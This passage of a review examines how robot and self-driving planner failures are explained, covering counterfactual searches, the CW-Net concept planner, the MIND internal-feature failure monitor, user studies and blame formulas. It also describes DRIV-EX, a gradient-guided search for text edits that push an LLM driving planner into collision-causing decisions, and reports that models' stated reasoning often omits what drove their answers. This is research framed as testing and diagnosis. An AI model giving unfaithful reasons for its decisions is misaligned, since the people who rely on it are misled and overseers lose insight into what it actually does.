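A search that returns "move the cabinet 0.10 m" has found a change that works, but a smaller change might work too. To check for one in steps of 1 cm, the engineer has to test every scene in which the objects have moved less than 10 cm in total. If each object can only slide back along one line, there are 55 such scenes with two objects and 92,378 with ten. Testing all 92,378 would take 51 hours at 2 seconds a run, and could still miss a smaller working change that lies between the 1 cm steps.

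A less demanding check is to compare X with arbitrary changes of the same size. The engineer could move 20 randomly chosen objects by 10 cm, one at a time, and run the planner after each move. If all 20 runs fail, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most about 14% of such moves would help, so the cabinet's effect is unusual. If half of them succeed, the failure was probably isolated, like those that Sadeghi and colleagues found.

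This check doesn't rule out a quite different remedy, such as a narrower robot or a smaller safety margin. It is therefore safer to conclude that moving the cabinet would have been enough than that the cabinet caused the failure.

### Same answers, different workings

Imagine two planners for the two-route room. One measures each gap and compares it with the robot's width. The other stores a table of answers for 441 combinations of cabinet and bin positions and returns the answer for the nearest combination. An engineer who tests those 441 scenes gets the same answers from both planners and concludes that both failed because the gap was too narrow for the robot, though only the first calculates a gap. If someone replaces the robot with one 0.50 m wide, the first planner finds a path past the cabinet, while the second still returns "no valid path".

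Testing a narrower robot would expose the stored table, but the engineer has to think of that test. In a room with 20 objects that may be present or absent, 1,000 runs leave more than a million scenes untested. Some differences between programs never affect the output. A program that finds the shortest path with A* and one that checks every possible route will return the same path on every map if both break ties in the same way.

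Somebody deciding whether to push the cabinet doesn't need to know whether the explanation is faithful, but an engineer who has to repair the planner or predict what it will do in a new room does.

An outsider can ask a language model for its reasons, but the answer may not be faithful either. *DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Turpin and colleagues in which models' written reasoning often left out the features that drove their answers. It also cites Barez and colleagues, who found that 63% of recent papers on autonomous systems treated such reasoning as a way to interpret the model. Query access allows a partial test of the stated reasons. If a driving model gives a truck as its reason for staying in lane, the engineer can delete the truck from the description and query the model again. If the model still stays in lane, the truck wasn't necessary for the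 decision.

### Rebuilding a driving planner around named concepts

Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional have tried to make a planner's reasons visible by changing how it decides. They call their method the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*).

The original planner receives a list of detected objects and generates 146 candidate trajectories. A neural network E combines each candidate τ with an encoded description h of the scene, and a final layer R scores how closely the candidate resembles human driving. The car follows the trajectory τ that maximises

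R(E(h, τ)).

CW-Net removes R and puts two new parts in its place. A classifier C turns the network's internal numbers into values for 8 or 10 concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new scoring layer R′ receives only those values, so the car now follows the trajectory that maximises

R′(C(E(h, τ))).

Training changes only the new parts of the network. It gives equal weight to wrong concept labels and to departures from the trajectory that the original planner chose. Kenny and colleagues trained one version on 500,000 labelled scenarios and another on 3 million. On nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, adding CW-Net changed the results by less than 1%.

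The main evidence that the concepts cause CW-Net's decisions is its design. Information can reach the final score only through the concept values, so the car's choice among the same candidates can't change unless those values change. Outside testing could not establish this, no matter how many times the planner was rerun. But the guarantee covers only CW-Net, the rebuilt planner, which learned to imitate the original planner's choices. The original may have made those choices for other reasons.

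The design also doesn't guarantee that the concept names are right. On scenarios held back from training, the classifier found 77% of the cases in which a concept applied, but only 23% of its positive answers were correct. Its average F1 score, which combines the two measures and has a maximum of 1, was 0.31. For "close to cyclist" it was almost zero. Yet the car drove about as well as before, so the concept values probably carry useful information that their names don't describe. Kenny and colleagues argue that poorly recognised concepts can be especially informative, because they may reveal something the planner has failed to learn.

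### Three surprises on a test track

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net on a real car with a display of the concept values and a safety driver who could take over at any time. They set only the general plan for each day and investigated surprises as they arose.

In the first case, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver steered the car further from some parked vehicles, the value fell and the car moved off again in self-driving mode. This case gives weaker evidence about how the planner works than CW-Net's design would suggest, because it used a simpler version in which the classifier ran beside the original scoring layer and did not influence the decision. Moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else nearby.

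Another time, the car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The value for "approaching stopped vehicle" had risen shortly before the stop, although no vehicle was ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, with a similar rise in that value and a similar fall in speed.

Removing the cone was an ordinary outside test, and it was enough to rule out the cone as the cause. The test couldn't suggest other possible causes, but the display helped with that. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner had matched the scene to training scenarios with stopped vehicles. They support this by showing that the car tended to slow down whenever the concept's value rose above 0.5. A more direct test would hold the concept at zero in the same spot and see whether the car drove on.

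The cyclist case shows how behaviour can hide the cause. The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, just as it would if its planner recognised cyclists, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The safety driver noticed this and began later tests from lower speeds. The team then found that perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner wasn't configured to take cyclists as input. The planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate backup system had braked.

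The car would presumably have driven on if the cyclist hadn't been there, so the cyclist passes the but-for test for the stop, even though the planner hadn't reacted to the cyclist. Someone testing only the whole car could easily have missed this. An engineer who could query the planner alone could have seen that its trajectory ran through the cyclist, so testing the right component might have revealed the same fault without CW-Net.

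The safety drivers learned that two of their explanations were wrong and that the car's apparent caution around cyclists came from its last line of defence. A driver who knows this can slow down or take over earlier, as MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* points out. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, explains that Motional used an earlier experimental planner with notable gaps, so the faults are weak evidence about its current cars.

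Kenny and colleagues also showed recordings of the three cases to 9 Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. After seeing the concept values, 8 of the 9 and 27 of the 30 improved at choosing the reason for the car's behaviour. A shift in confidence towards the correct answer counted as an improvement. The concept values pointed towards the answers the researchers counted as correct, so the result mainly shows that people could read the display.

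In a larger study, 99 people watched clips of a car on public roads in Las Vegas. A human drove the car for safety reasons, and the researchers selected stretches where the driving resembled the planner's. One group saw the concept values and the other saw the car's speed and steering. In surprising situations, the first group did better at recognising what the car was responding to (by 1.29 standard deviations), understanding why it acted (1.00) and predicting what it would do (0.61). In unsurprising situations, the first group scored about half a standard deviation lower on understanding. That difference wasn't significant after a correction for multiple tests, but it could still be real.

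### Reading features inside a robot's network

CW-Net alters the planner, but Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, leave the model unchanged and try to read its internal numbers. Their monitor, MIND, works with vision-language-action models. In their example, a gripper closes just short of a bowl, and nobody can tell from outside whether the model located the bowl incorrectly or closed the gripper too early.

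A single internal number rarely has a clear meaning, because the network mixes many quantities together. MIND therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal vector x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set:

x ≈ b + Σ αᵢuᵢ, with almost all αᵢ equal to zero.

Here b is a fixed vector, uᵢ is a direction, and αᵢ is the strength of feature i. The autoencoder learns by minimising the squared difference between x and this sum, plus λΣαᵢ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active at once.

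MIND then compares each feature's activity with a fixed list of facts, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper will close next". It names a feature after a fact only if the fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active. The feature must also be active in a minimum share of the cases where the fact is true. The name counts as valid only if it passes again on recordings not used to choose it. For OpenVLA, these recordings included a task that was new to MIND. The same rule produced no valid names for individual neurons or for an untrained copy of OpenVLA.

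Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study by Swann and colleagues, which concluded that most of the features it found inside a network respond only to particular scenes or episodes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute that conclusion to how the earlier study prepared and named its features. What investigators find inside a network therefore depends partly on the tools they use.

A feature can be active whenever the gripper is about to close and still have no influence on it. To test for influence, the researchers held individual features at a high value while the simulated robot moved. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the expected direction for 12 of 14 movement concepts. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random changes of the same size had little effect.

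In the same test on another model, π0.5, the arm moved along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Holding the feature for movement along +x at a high value cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the feature's name is still correct and that π0.5 encodes its decisions in an unexpected way. Either way, an engineer who relied on the name alone would have pushed the robot in the wrong direction.

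During a run, MIND records which named features are active, how long they have been active and how often they switch on and off. Its failure score is a sum of these measurements with fitted weights, so MIND can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed to an alarm. This explains the alarm faithfully, but not necessarily the robot's failure. The tests with held features showed that some features move the arm, but not that correcting the blamed feature would have saved a failed attempt.

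The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random failed attempt above a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. In simulation with π0.5, MIND scored 0.991 and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 0.988 and 6% for a monitor that used all the internal numbers without names. On a physical robot, MIND scored only 0.70 for placing a pot and lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, and the uncertainty range for each score included 0.5. The operator had stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little for a monitor to detect. A variant of MIND caught 8 of the 11 stove failures with one false alarm.

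MIND was much worse at identifying the kind of failure. A language model turned MIND's record into a short diagnosis, which named the right category for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover all the stages at which a task can fail.

### What gradients add to the search

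Inside access can also speed up a search for counterfactuals. DRIV-EX does this for a language model that reads a written description of highway traffic and decides whether to change lanes. It searches for a small edit to the description that turns a safe decision into one that would lead to a collision. The same search could also run from a dangerous decision to a safe one.

The program represents each piece of text as a list of numbers that can vary continuously. It calculates how the loss

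−log P(target decision | description)

changes with those numbers and adjusts them to make the target decision more likely. The adjusted numbers usually don't correspond to sensible text, so a language model rewrites the description, guided by both the adjusted numbers and the original wording. It may change only details such as a vehicle's type, speed and position. The program runs the planner on each new description and, after 15 rounds, returns the closest one that changes the decision.

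Cardiel and colleagues tested planners built on three language models, counting a success when a method changed the planner's decision using a fluent description close to the original. DRIV-EX succeeded in 61% of cases with Llama 3, 69% with Mistral and 34% with Qwen2.5. The best rival, an adapted version of PEZ, succeeded in 49%, 43% and 30%. PEZ changed the decision more often than DRIV-EX did, but met the fluency and closeness requirements less often. Both methods use gradients, so these results don't show how much gradients add to query access.

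Two older studies compared gradient-based and gradient-free searches for failures. One of them, *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022), adjusted the steering and acceleration of simulated cars to make them collide with a car under test. With four cars and 80 time steps, a search would have to choose 640 numbers, which is difficult without a gradient. The gradient-based method had a 20% higher success rate than gradient-free optimisation.

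Most of that advantage didn't require access to the tested planner. KING calculates gradients through a simple formula for how cars move, and ignores how the tested car's decisions would change in response. It reruns the planner in every round, so the planner can still react. Hanselmann and colleagues could therefore test one driving system even though they couldn't calculate gradients through the simulated camera and laser images it received. When they did include gradients through another planner, the extra computing time led to worse results within the same budget. The joint optimisation of path and furniture, which was 4,000 times faster than evolutionary search, also got its gradients from a model of the scene.

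Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, made a cleaner comparison by using two nearly identical search methods. From a current scene x, the gradient-based one proposes

x′ = x + ε∇log p(x) + noise,

where p(x) is larger for scenes that are both plausible and likely to cause a failure, and ε is the step size. If the gradient is zero, only the noise remains, and the method becomes a random walk, which was the gradient-free alternative. RADIUM alternates between finding failures and adjusting the robot's control program to avoid them. With gradients, its solutions had up to 10 times lower cost, a measure of bad performance, and it needed up to half as many rounds. These are the best cases. They also required a simulator, and where necessary an image generator, through which the program could calculate gradients.

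In both studies, gradients made failing scenes easier to find, but someone still had to run the system to confirm the failure. The same doubts about simulators, chance and alternative changes apply whether a scene was found with gradients or by evolutionary search.

### Does looking inside beat asking more questions?

Demonstrations of methods that look inside a model often don't compare the results with what an outsider could have learned. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues made this comparison in *Pando*, using language models instead of robots. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from 10 pieces of information, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of them. An automated investigator saw 10 decisions by each model and had to predict others. In some tests, it also received the output of one inside method.

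| Information available besides the 10 decisions | Model gives no reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

When the models gave true reasons, asking for them worked better than any inside method. When they gave false reasons or none, the best gradient method improved predictions by about 4 or 5 percentage points over using the decisions alone, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. An outside method that correctly assumed the hidden rule was a decision tree scored 77.1% when the models gave no reasons and 78.5% when they gave false ones. Knowing what kind of rule to look for therefore helped nearly as much as the gradients when the models gave false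 reasons, but less than half as much when they gave none.

Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on the benefit. Let I be the information that an inside method provides about the model's next answer, beyond what the investigator already has from the queries, the stated reasons and the new input. For the best possible predictor, the gain in accuracy is at most

√(I/2).

If I is 0.005 nats, the gain can't exceed 5 percentage points. If the inside method reveals only what the queries have already shown, both I and the gain are zero.

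The hidden rules were simpler than a robot's planner, but no method did well on the hardest ones, which had four relevant pieces of information. The best gradient method was right only 61% of the time on these. The sparse autoencoders were also ready-made, whereas Ahmed and colleagues fitted theirs to each robot model, so the poor result doesn't carry over directly to MIND. However, Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND mainly with another inside monitor. Their one outside comparison was a simple alarm for attempts that took unusually long. It went off 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for MIND.

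### What inside methods need

An accident investigator can't add CW-Net to a closed planner. The method needs the network's weights, the original training data and concept labels for that data. Motional hasn't released its planner's weights because of intellectual property restrictions. MIND needs the network's internal values during each run, and DRIV-EX needs gradients. For a commercial planner, all of these depend on the maker's cooperation. A maker could let investigators run these methods on its own premises, but the investigators would have to trust that the network they inspected was the one in the robot.

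Even with that cooperation, an investigator should test a concept's name before relying on it. The cone test did part of this for CW-Net by changing the scene. MIND went further by changing the features, and found that a correctly named feature in π0.5 moved the arm the wrong way.

None of these methods applies to an A* planner, because it has no neural network. Access still helps, since an engineer can read the code and settings. For example, someone with the settings file can look up the undocumented 5 cm clearance that the manufacturer's planner keeps on each side of the robot. An outsider can find the narrowest acceptable gap to within 1 cm in six runs, by repeatedly halving the range between 0.60 m and 1 m. This shows that the planner needs a gap of about 0.70 m for a robot 0.60 m wide, but not whether the extra 10 cm comes from a deliberate safety margin or from the way the planner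 rounds obstacles to the cells of its map.

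## Do these explanations help people understand and repair failures?

Knowing that a planner needs an extra 10 cm of width is useful only if somebody can act on it. Researchers have tested explanations on people by asking how satisfied they are, whether they can predict what the robot will do, and whether they can find a remedy. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

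### Feeling informed

People want to know why a robot has failed. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched videos of a robot failing to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of the robot's reach, but the viewers weren't told this. In all six versions of the video, viewers thought the robot should explain itself.

Most studies measure how people rate explanations. For example, roboticists rated the prototypes of Brandão and colleagues without having to diagnose or repair anything. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compares three explanation designs using questionnaires on satisfaction and trust. Participants found the most informative design more complete than a simpler one. They also rated the robot as more dependable with that design, but the difference was no longer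 significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Ratings can also reflect what the robot does. In *REX* (2024), a robot that couldn't carry out a request either did nothing or took some other action to help, and its explanation differed between the two conditions. Trust and satisfaction also differed strongly, and one participant called the robot that did nothing frustrating. Some of the satisfaction probably came from the help rather than the explanation.

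de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Explainability*, measured both how well people felt they understood a robot and how well they did on a test. In virtual reality, 24 people watched a robot drive among five obstacles for 3 seconds, then ranked the obstacles by their importance to the robot's neural network. Each person did this in 48 scenes. In some, a glowing outline marked each object, with a thicker line for a higher attribution score. In others, participants saw the robot's laser beams, both displays or neither.

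The researchers compared each ranking with the order of the attribution scores using Kendall's τ. Five objects form ten pairs. If a participant puts C pairs in the right order and D in the wrong order, then, ignoring ties,

τ = (C − D) / 10.

The average was 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without them, or about 7.6 correctly ordered pairs instead of 7.1. This small gain is hard to interpret because the outlines displayed the same scores that determined the right answer. The gain shows that people could partly read the display, but not that they could predict what the robot would do next. The scores covered only the robot's forward speed, and the outlines didn't show whether an object made the robot speed up or slow down.

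Without any display, participants rated their awareness of how the robot processed information at 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Laser beams alone raised this to 5.5, about the same as with the outlines, but didn't significantly improve the rankings. Neither display significantly changed how much participants said they trusted the robot.

### Predicting what the robot will do

Love, Andriella and Alenyà tested prediction in *What Would I Do If...?* with a robot in the entrance hall of a university building. For four days, the robot tried to start conversations with passers-by, and anyone who approached could take a one-question test on its tablet. The analysis includes 92 people, randomly divided into three groups.

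One group saw only a description of the robot's latest decision, such as "I tried to get Person A to talk to me." Another also saw the reason, for example that Person A was looking at the robot. The last group saw the reason and a counterfactual statement about whom the robot would have addressed if Person A had been looking elsewhere. Everyone then had to predict the robot's choice if an extra person joined the scene. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1.

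| Information given | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 30 | 0.06 |
| Decision and reason | 31 | 0.23 |
| Decision, reason and counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 |

The reason seemed to help, and the counterfactual seemed to cancel the benefit. Love and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant in their regressions. But individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the difference between two groups of this size has a standard error of about 0.23. Both differences are smaller than that, so a simple comparison of averages wouldn't detect either. These results justify testing counterfactual statements on users before adding them, but they aren't strong evidence that the statements do harm.

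The researchers suggest that the extra sentence may have given people too much to take in. People may also have inferred from it that the robot wanted to talk to someone else and had settled for Person A.

The study concerns a robot's choice of whom to greet rather than a failed plan, and participants could use the counterfactual only to answer the question. Someone beside a stuck robot who reads "the robot would fit if the cabinet were 10 cm further back" can move the cabinet, so the extra sentence may be worth reading.

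### Finding the remedy

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, asked what a message has to contain for a non-expert to help a robot. They showed 70 people a simulated robot that was supposed to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot failed for one of six reasons, such as the object being hidden, too far away or too close to other objects. Each reason had one correct remedy.

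Participants first diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with the kind of message assigned to their group. A fifth group never received a message.

| Message contains | Example for a hidden object |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot couldn't find the object. |
| Failed action and reason | It couldn't find the object because something hides it from view. |
| Last completed action and failed action | It finished scanning but couldn't find the object. |
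| All three | It finished scanning but couldn't find the object because something hides it from view. |

Messages that gave the reason for a failure helped people identify its cause better than no message or messages that left the reason out. They also helped people choose the remedy, compared with no message, although the evidence for this was weaker. Mentioning the last completed action helped too, and Das and colleagues conclude that messages with both work best. These were especially valuable for faults inside the robot, which people can't see in the scene.

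This supports telling a user that the cabinet leaves too little room instead of only reporting "no valid path". However, participants chose remedies on a screen and didn't carry them out. They also learned their score after every failure, so over 18 failures they could get used to a short list of causes. A real room has no such list, and a failure there may have several possible remedies.

In a second study, with 41 people, a neural network trained on examples from the kitchen wrote the full messages for a robot in an office. People who read these messages did about as well as people who read handwritten ones. The paper calls the two equally effective, but groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to rule out a moderate difference. People who read the network's messages were better at choosing the remedy than people who got no message, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance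 (p = 0.060).

According to Civic and Responsible AI, Wu and Brandão's explanations of the form "robot links X are not long enough" helped people more than other methods did to understand what the robot was trying to do, why it failed and how a different design could have succeeded. People were also more satisfied with them and reported a better understanding of the robot's capabilities. The explanation may prompt users to move the cup closer, since they can't lengthen the arm.

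A robot can explain a failure through motion, without words. In *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018), a robot that can't do a task moves to show what it is attempting. These motions helped people understand the goal and the obstacle, and made them more willing to work with the robot again.

In a study summarised by Civic and Responsible AI, Eifler, Brandão and colleagues (2022) asked 100 crowd workers in each of three planning domains to find a good compromise between conflicting wishes. Some workers could ask why a plan lacked a property they wanted, and the program showed what they would have to give up to get it. These workers found better compromises than those without explanations.

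In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), participants worked with a robot that inspected buildings for threats. When the robot had a faulty camera and missed threats, participants who received better explanations tended to make better decisions.

None of these results shows people getting a stuck robot moving again. In the closest case, the safety driver in the CW-Net tests steered away from parked vehicles after looking at the concept display, but this was a single incident without a comparison group.

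A direct test would put people in front of a stuck robot, give a random half of them an explanation, and count how many in each group get the robot to its goal. Researchers would need nearly 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 40% to 60%. The groups in the first study by Das and colleagues had 13 to 15 people.

### One failure, three audiences

Suppose a cabinet leaves a gap of 0.66 m, but the planner needs 0.70 m with its 5 cm safety margin. The most useful explanation depends on what the person hearing it can change.

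| Person | Can change | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The furniture | Pushing the cabinet back 4 cm would open the route. |
| Operator | The settings | The planner keeps 5 cm clear on each side, and 3 cm would be enough here. |
| Developer | The program | This map, goal, software version and settings file reproduce the failure in 20 runs out of 20. |

The operator needs to know about the 5 cm clearance and why somebody chose it, because a smaller clearance may be unsafe. The bystander doesn't need this information. A developer has to reproduce the failure to find the code responsible and check a correction, so a reduced scene from delta debugging is more useful to them than advice about the cabinet.

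A counterfactual explanation has no practical advantage over a causal one when the listener can't change any of the relevant conditions. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compares the two kinds of explanation for smart-home behaviour in a study with 17 people whom the researchers knew personally. The counterfactual described a specific fix in some scenes, but in others nobody could change any of the relevant conditions, and the two explanations differed only in their wording.

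The roboticists who rated the prototypes also thought that different explanations suit different people, though they were speculating about other people's needs. One considered the explanation about starting guesses better for experts. Another thought the clarifying answer ("did you mean this trajectory?") could be trivial for experts and would suit lay users better, but a third found its wording too hard for lay users.

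The studies are hard to compare because their participants differed in expertise. Das and colleagues wanted novices, so they excluded anyone who diagnosed all the failures correctly without help, whereas the roboticists were experts. A long message that helps a novice find a hidden object may contain nothing new to a roboticist. The studies also measured different outcomes, so their results can't be combined into a ranking of explanations.

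### When the explanation is wrong

A user who reads "the cabinet is in the way" can't tell from the sentence whether the cabinet blocked the route or the planner ran out of time. If wrong explanations are as convincing as right ones, they can lead people to trust a faulty diagnosis or a faulty robot.

The main studies of robot explanations weren't designed to test how people respond to wrong explanations. The four explanations that the roboticists rated came from working prototypes, the outlines in virtual reality matched the attribution scores by design, and the summary of Wu and Brandão's study mentions no deliberately wrong explanations. Das and colleagues may have shown participants some by accident. Ten trained versions of their network produced the right message 82% of the time on average, and participants saw messages from the best version. The network sometimes confused an object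 that was too far away with one that was too close to others, and these problems have different remedies. They didn't report separately how people responded to the network's mistakes.

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) deliberately tested wrong explanations. They showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car that always drove correctly. Each scenario came with an accurate explanation, one that gave the wrong reason for the car's action, and one that was wrong about both the action and the reason. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) gives the average ratings.

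| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car | Preference for relying on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.59 | 3.65 |
| Wrong reason | 3.48 | 2.43 |
| Wrong action and reason | 2.71 | 1.60 |

Wrong explanations also made participants less confident in the car's driving, even where it deserved their trust. The car drove identically in all three versions. But the errors were easier to notice because participants could see the road and watched the same scenes with different explanations. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts often missed errors in explanations and believed the system anyway.

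Developers can also react strongly to errors in explanations. In *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), software engineers rated explanations that a language model wrote for boundary tests, which examine where a small change in the input alters a program's behaviour. They gave a much lower rating to one explanation that contained invented information.

Most people can't check a planner's geometry by eye. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who couldn't easily check an answer, though it used exam problems instead of robots. High-school graduates saw a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. Half of the answers were wrong. The last column below is derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

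| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a more cautious conclusion. Each group had about 25 people, so differences below about 14 percentage points, including all those in the last column, could be due to chance. Reasoning text and one-sided arguments also raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones, though people who saw them still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

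Questionnaires may not reveal whether people have noticed a bad explanation. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compares faithful explanations of a highly accurate classifier with random ones. Users reported the same trust in both cases, but followed the classifier's recommendations more often when the explanations were faithful.

More transparency doesn't always prevent misplaced trust. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to believe the robot whether its communication was low or high in transparency.

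A bystander can test an explanation by following its advice, but a randomized planner may then succeed by luck. Suppose the planner finds a path in 30% of runs, and an explanation wrongly blames a chair for a failure. If the bystander moves the chair and lets the robot try up to three times, the planner has about a 66% chance of finding a path. The bystander will then probably believe that the chair was the problem and have little reason to put it back and try again.

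## What can these explanations contribute to transparency and accountability?

When a robot's failure harms someone, courts, insurers and regulators have to decide who pays and who must change their practice. An explanation that a small change to the room would have prevented the failure gives them only part of the information they need.

### Cause, standard and responsibility

Suppose a hospital uses the round robot, which is 0.60 m wide, to carry medicine. A cabinet leaves a gap of 0.50 m on the only route to a ward. The robot stops, and a patient gets a dose two hours late. An engineer reruns the planner and finds that it would have succeeded with the cabinet 0.10 m further back. The cabinet's position therefore passes the but-for test and counts as a cause.

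Whether anybody fell short of a standard is a separate question, which must be answered from documents. If the maker's contract promised a robot that fits through any 0.50 m gap, the maker broke its promise and the cabinet's position was acceptable. If the manual instead required the hospital to keep 0.70 m clear, the hospital did not follow it. The planner returns the same results in both cases, so rerunning it cannot distinguish them.

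Someone also has to answer for the failure. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) describes accountability as an actor justifying its decisions and facing consequences for them. The hospital may have to compensate the patient even if the maker broke its promise, and may then recover the money from the maker. Some laws make a company pay even when it is not at fault.

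The wording of an explanation can hide these differences. "The cabinet stood 0.10 m too close" is true if it means too close for this robot to pass. A manager may think it means that the hospital should have put the cabinet further back, which the engineer hasn't shown. "The robot would have fitted with the cabinet 0.10 m further back" is less likely to be misread that way.

### Choosing what may change

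A search for the smallest helpful change can return only the kinds of change that someone has permitted. In the hospital, the choice of which kinds to permit determines who looks responsible for the failure.

| The search may change | Answer | Who seems to be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The furniture | The cabinet 0.10 m further back | Whoever placed the cabinet |
| The user's command | A goal on the near side of the gap | The nurse who set the goal |
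| The robot's body | A robot 0.10 m narrower | The maker |
| The planner's settings | None | Nobody |

The first three answers are all true. The last search finds nothing because the problem is infeasible. A better program might still have called a nurse as soon as it found the route blocked, but a search over planner settings can't find that remedy, so a reader could conclude from the empty result that the software was not at fault.

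The engineer who runs the search usually makes this choice. If only the maker has a copy of the planner, that engineer probably works for the maker.

Following the advice to make explanations actionable introduces another bias if they are later used as evidence. An explanation written for a bystander will always name something within the bystander's control, because the program excluded everything else.

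An engineer can reduce the problem by publishing the list of permitted changes with the answer. The hospital's expert can then rerun the search with a different list, which requires only query access. The two sides may still disagree about which list is right, because that depends on who had a duty to do what.

### Dividing blame by formula

Triantafyllou and colleagues study how to divide blame among several agents that act together over many steps. For a robot, the agents might be the scanner, the planner and a human operator. Let J(π) be the total reward the team can expect when its agents follow the joint policy π, with later rewards counting for less. If π* is the best joint policy and πᵇ is the one the agents followed, the loss to divide is

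Δ = J(π*) − J(πᵇ).

For any group S of agents, Δ_S is the improvement the group could have achieved by acting as well as possible while everyone else behaved as before.

The simplest score, marginal contribution, gives each agent the improvement it could have achieved alone. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much total blame as possible without blaming any group for more than the improvement that group could have achieved. Average participation, which Triantafyllou and colleagues introduce, divides each possible group's Δ_S equally among the members who can make a difference, then averages over the groups.

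The scores below are for a scanner and a planner, with a loss of 1 when the robot fails. They cover one failure that correcting either component would prevent, as in the clearance example, and another that would be prevented only by correcting both.

| Method | Either correction is enough | Both corrections are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 each | 0 each |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 in total, in any split | 0 each |
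| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Average participation | 1/2 each | 1/6 each |

Marginal contribution assigns twice the actual loss in one case and nothing in the other. Shapley values always add up to the loss, but they have a different fault. Suppose the scanner team can choose between two noise filters, and the robot's success rate depends on both the filter and the planner.

| | Present planner | Planner at its best |
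|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 50% | 100% |
| New filter | 60% | 60% |

With two agents, the scanner's Shapley value is the average of how much better it could have done with the present planner and how much better it could have done with the planner at its best. With the old filter, these shortfalls are 0.10 and 0, so the scanner's blame is 0.05. With the new filter, they are 0 and 0.40, so its blame is 0.20. The scanner team's change therefore raised the success rate from 50% to 60% but quadrupled the scanner's blame.

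Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this fault while meeting three other conditions: the scores add up to the whole loss, agents with equal contributions get equal blame, and agents who make no difference get none. Average participation avoids the fault as long as the same agents remain able to make a difference, but it leaves part of the loss unassigned. For example, it leaves two thirds unassigned when both corrections are needed.

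These formulas require knowledge of how every agent behaves, which an outsider can only estimate. In simulations, putting the best estimate into the Shapley formula typically gave some agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. A more cautious method gives each agent the lowest score that fits the evidence. Triantafyllou and colleagues name this principle after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. With this method, an investigator who has few test runs may be able to assign hardly any blame.

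Even an exact score wouldn't show that an agent had broken a rule, because Δ measures the distance from the best possible behaviour, which contracts and laws rarely require. Somebody also has to decide how much a late delivery matters compared with a collision, and who counts as an agent. If only the robot's modules count, none of the blame can go to the manager who bought a robot too wide for the building.

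### What a replay needs

Investigators can rerun a failed plan only if somebody recorded the planner's inputs. In 2017, Winfield and Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), it should store sensor inputs, motor commands, internal status and high-level decisions, all with the date and time. It would be secure and rugged, and would overwrite its oldest data.

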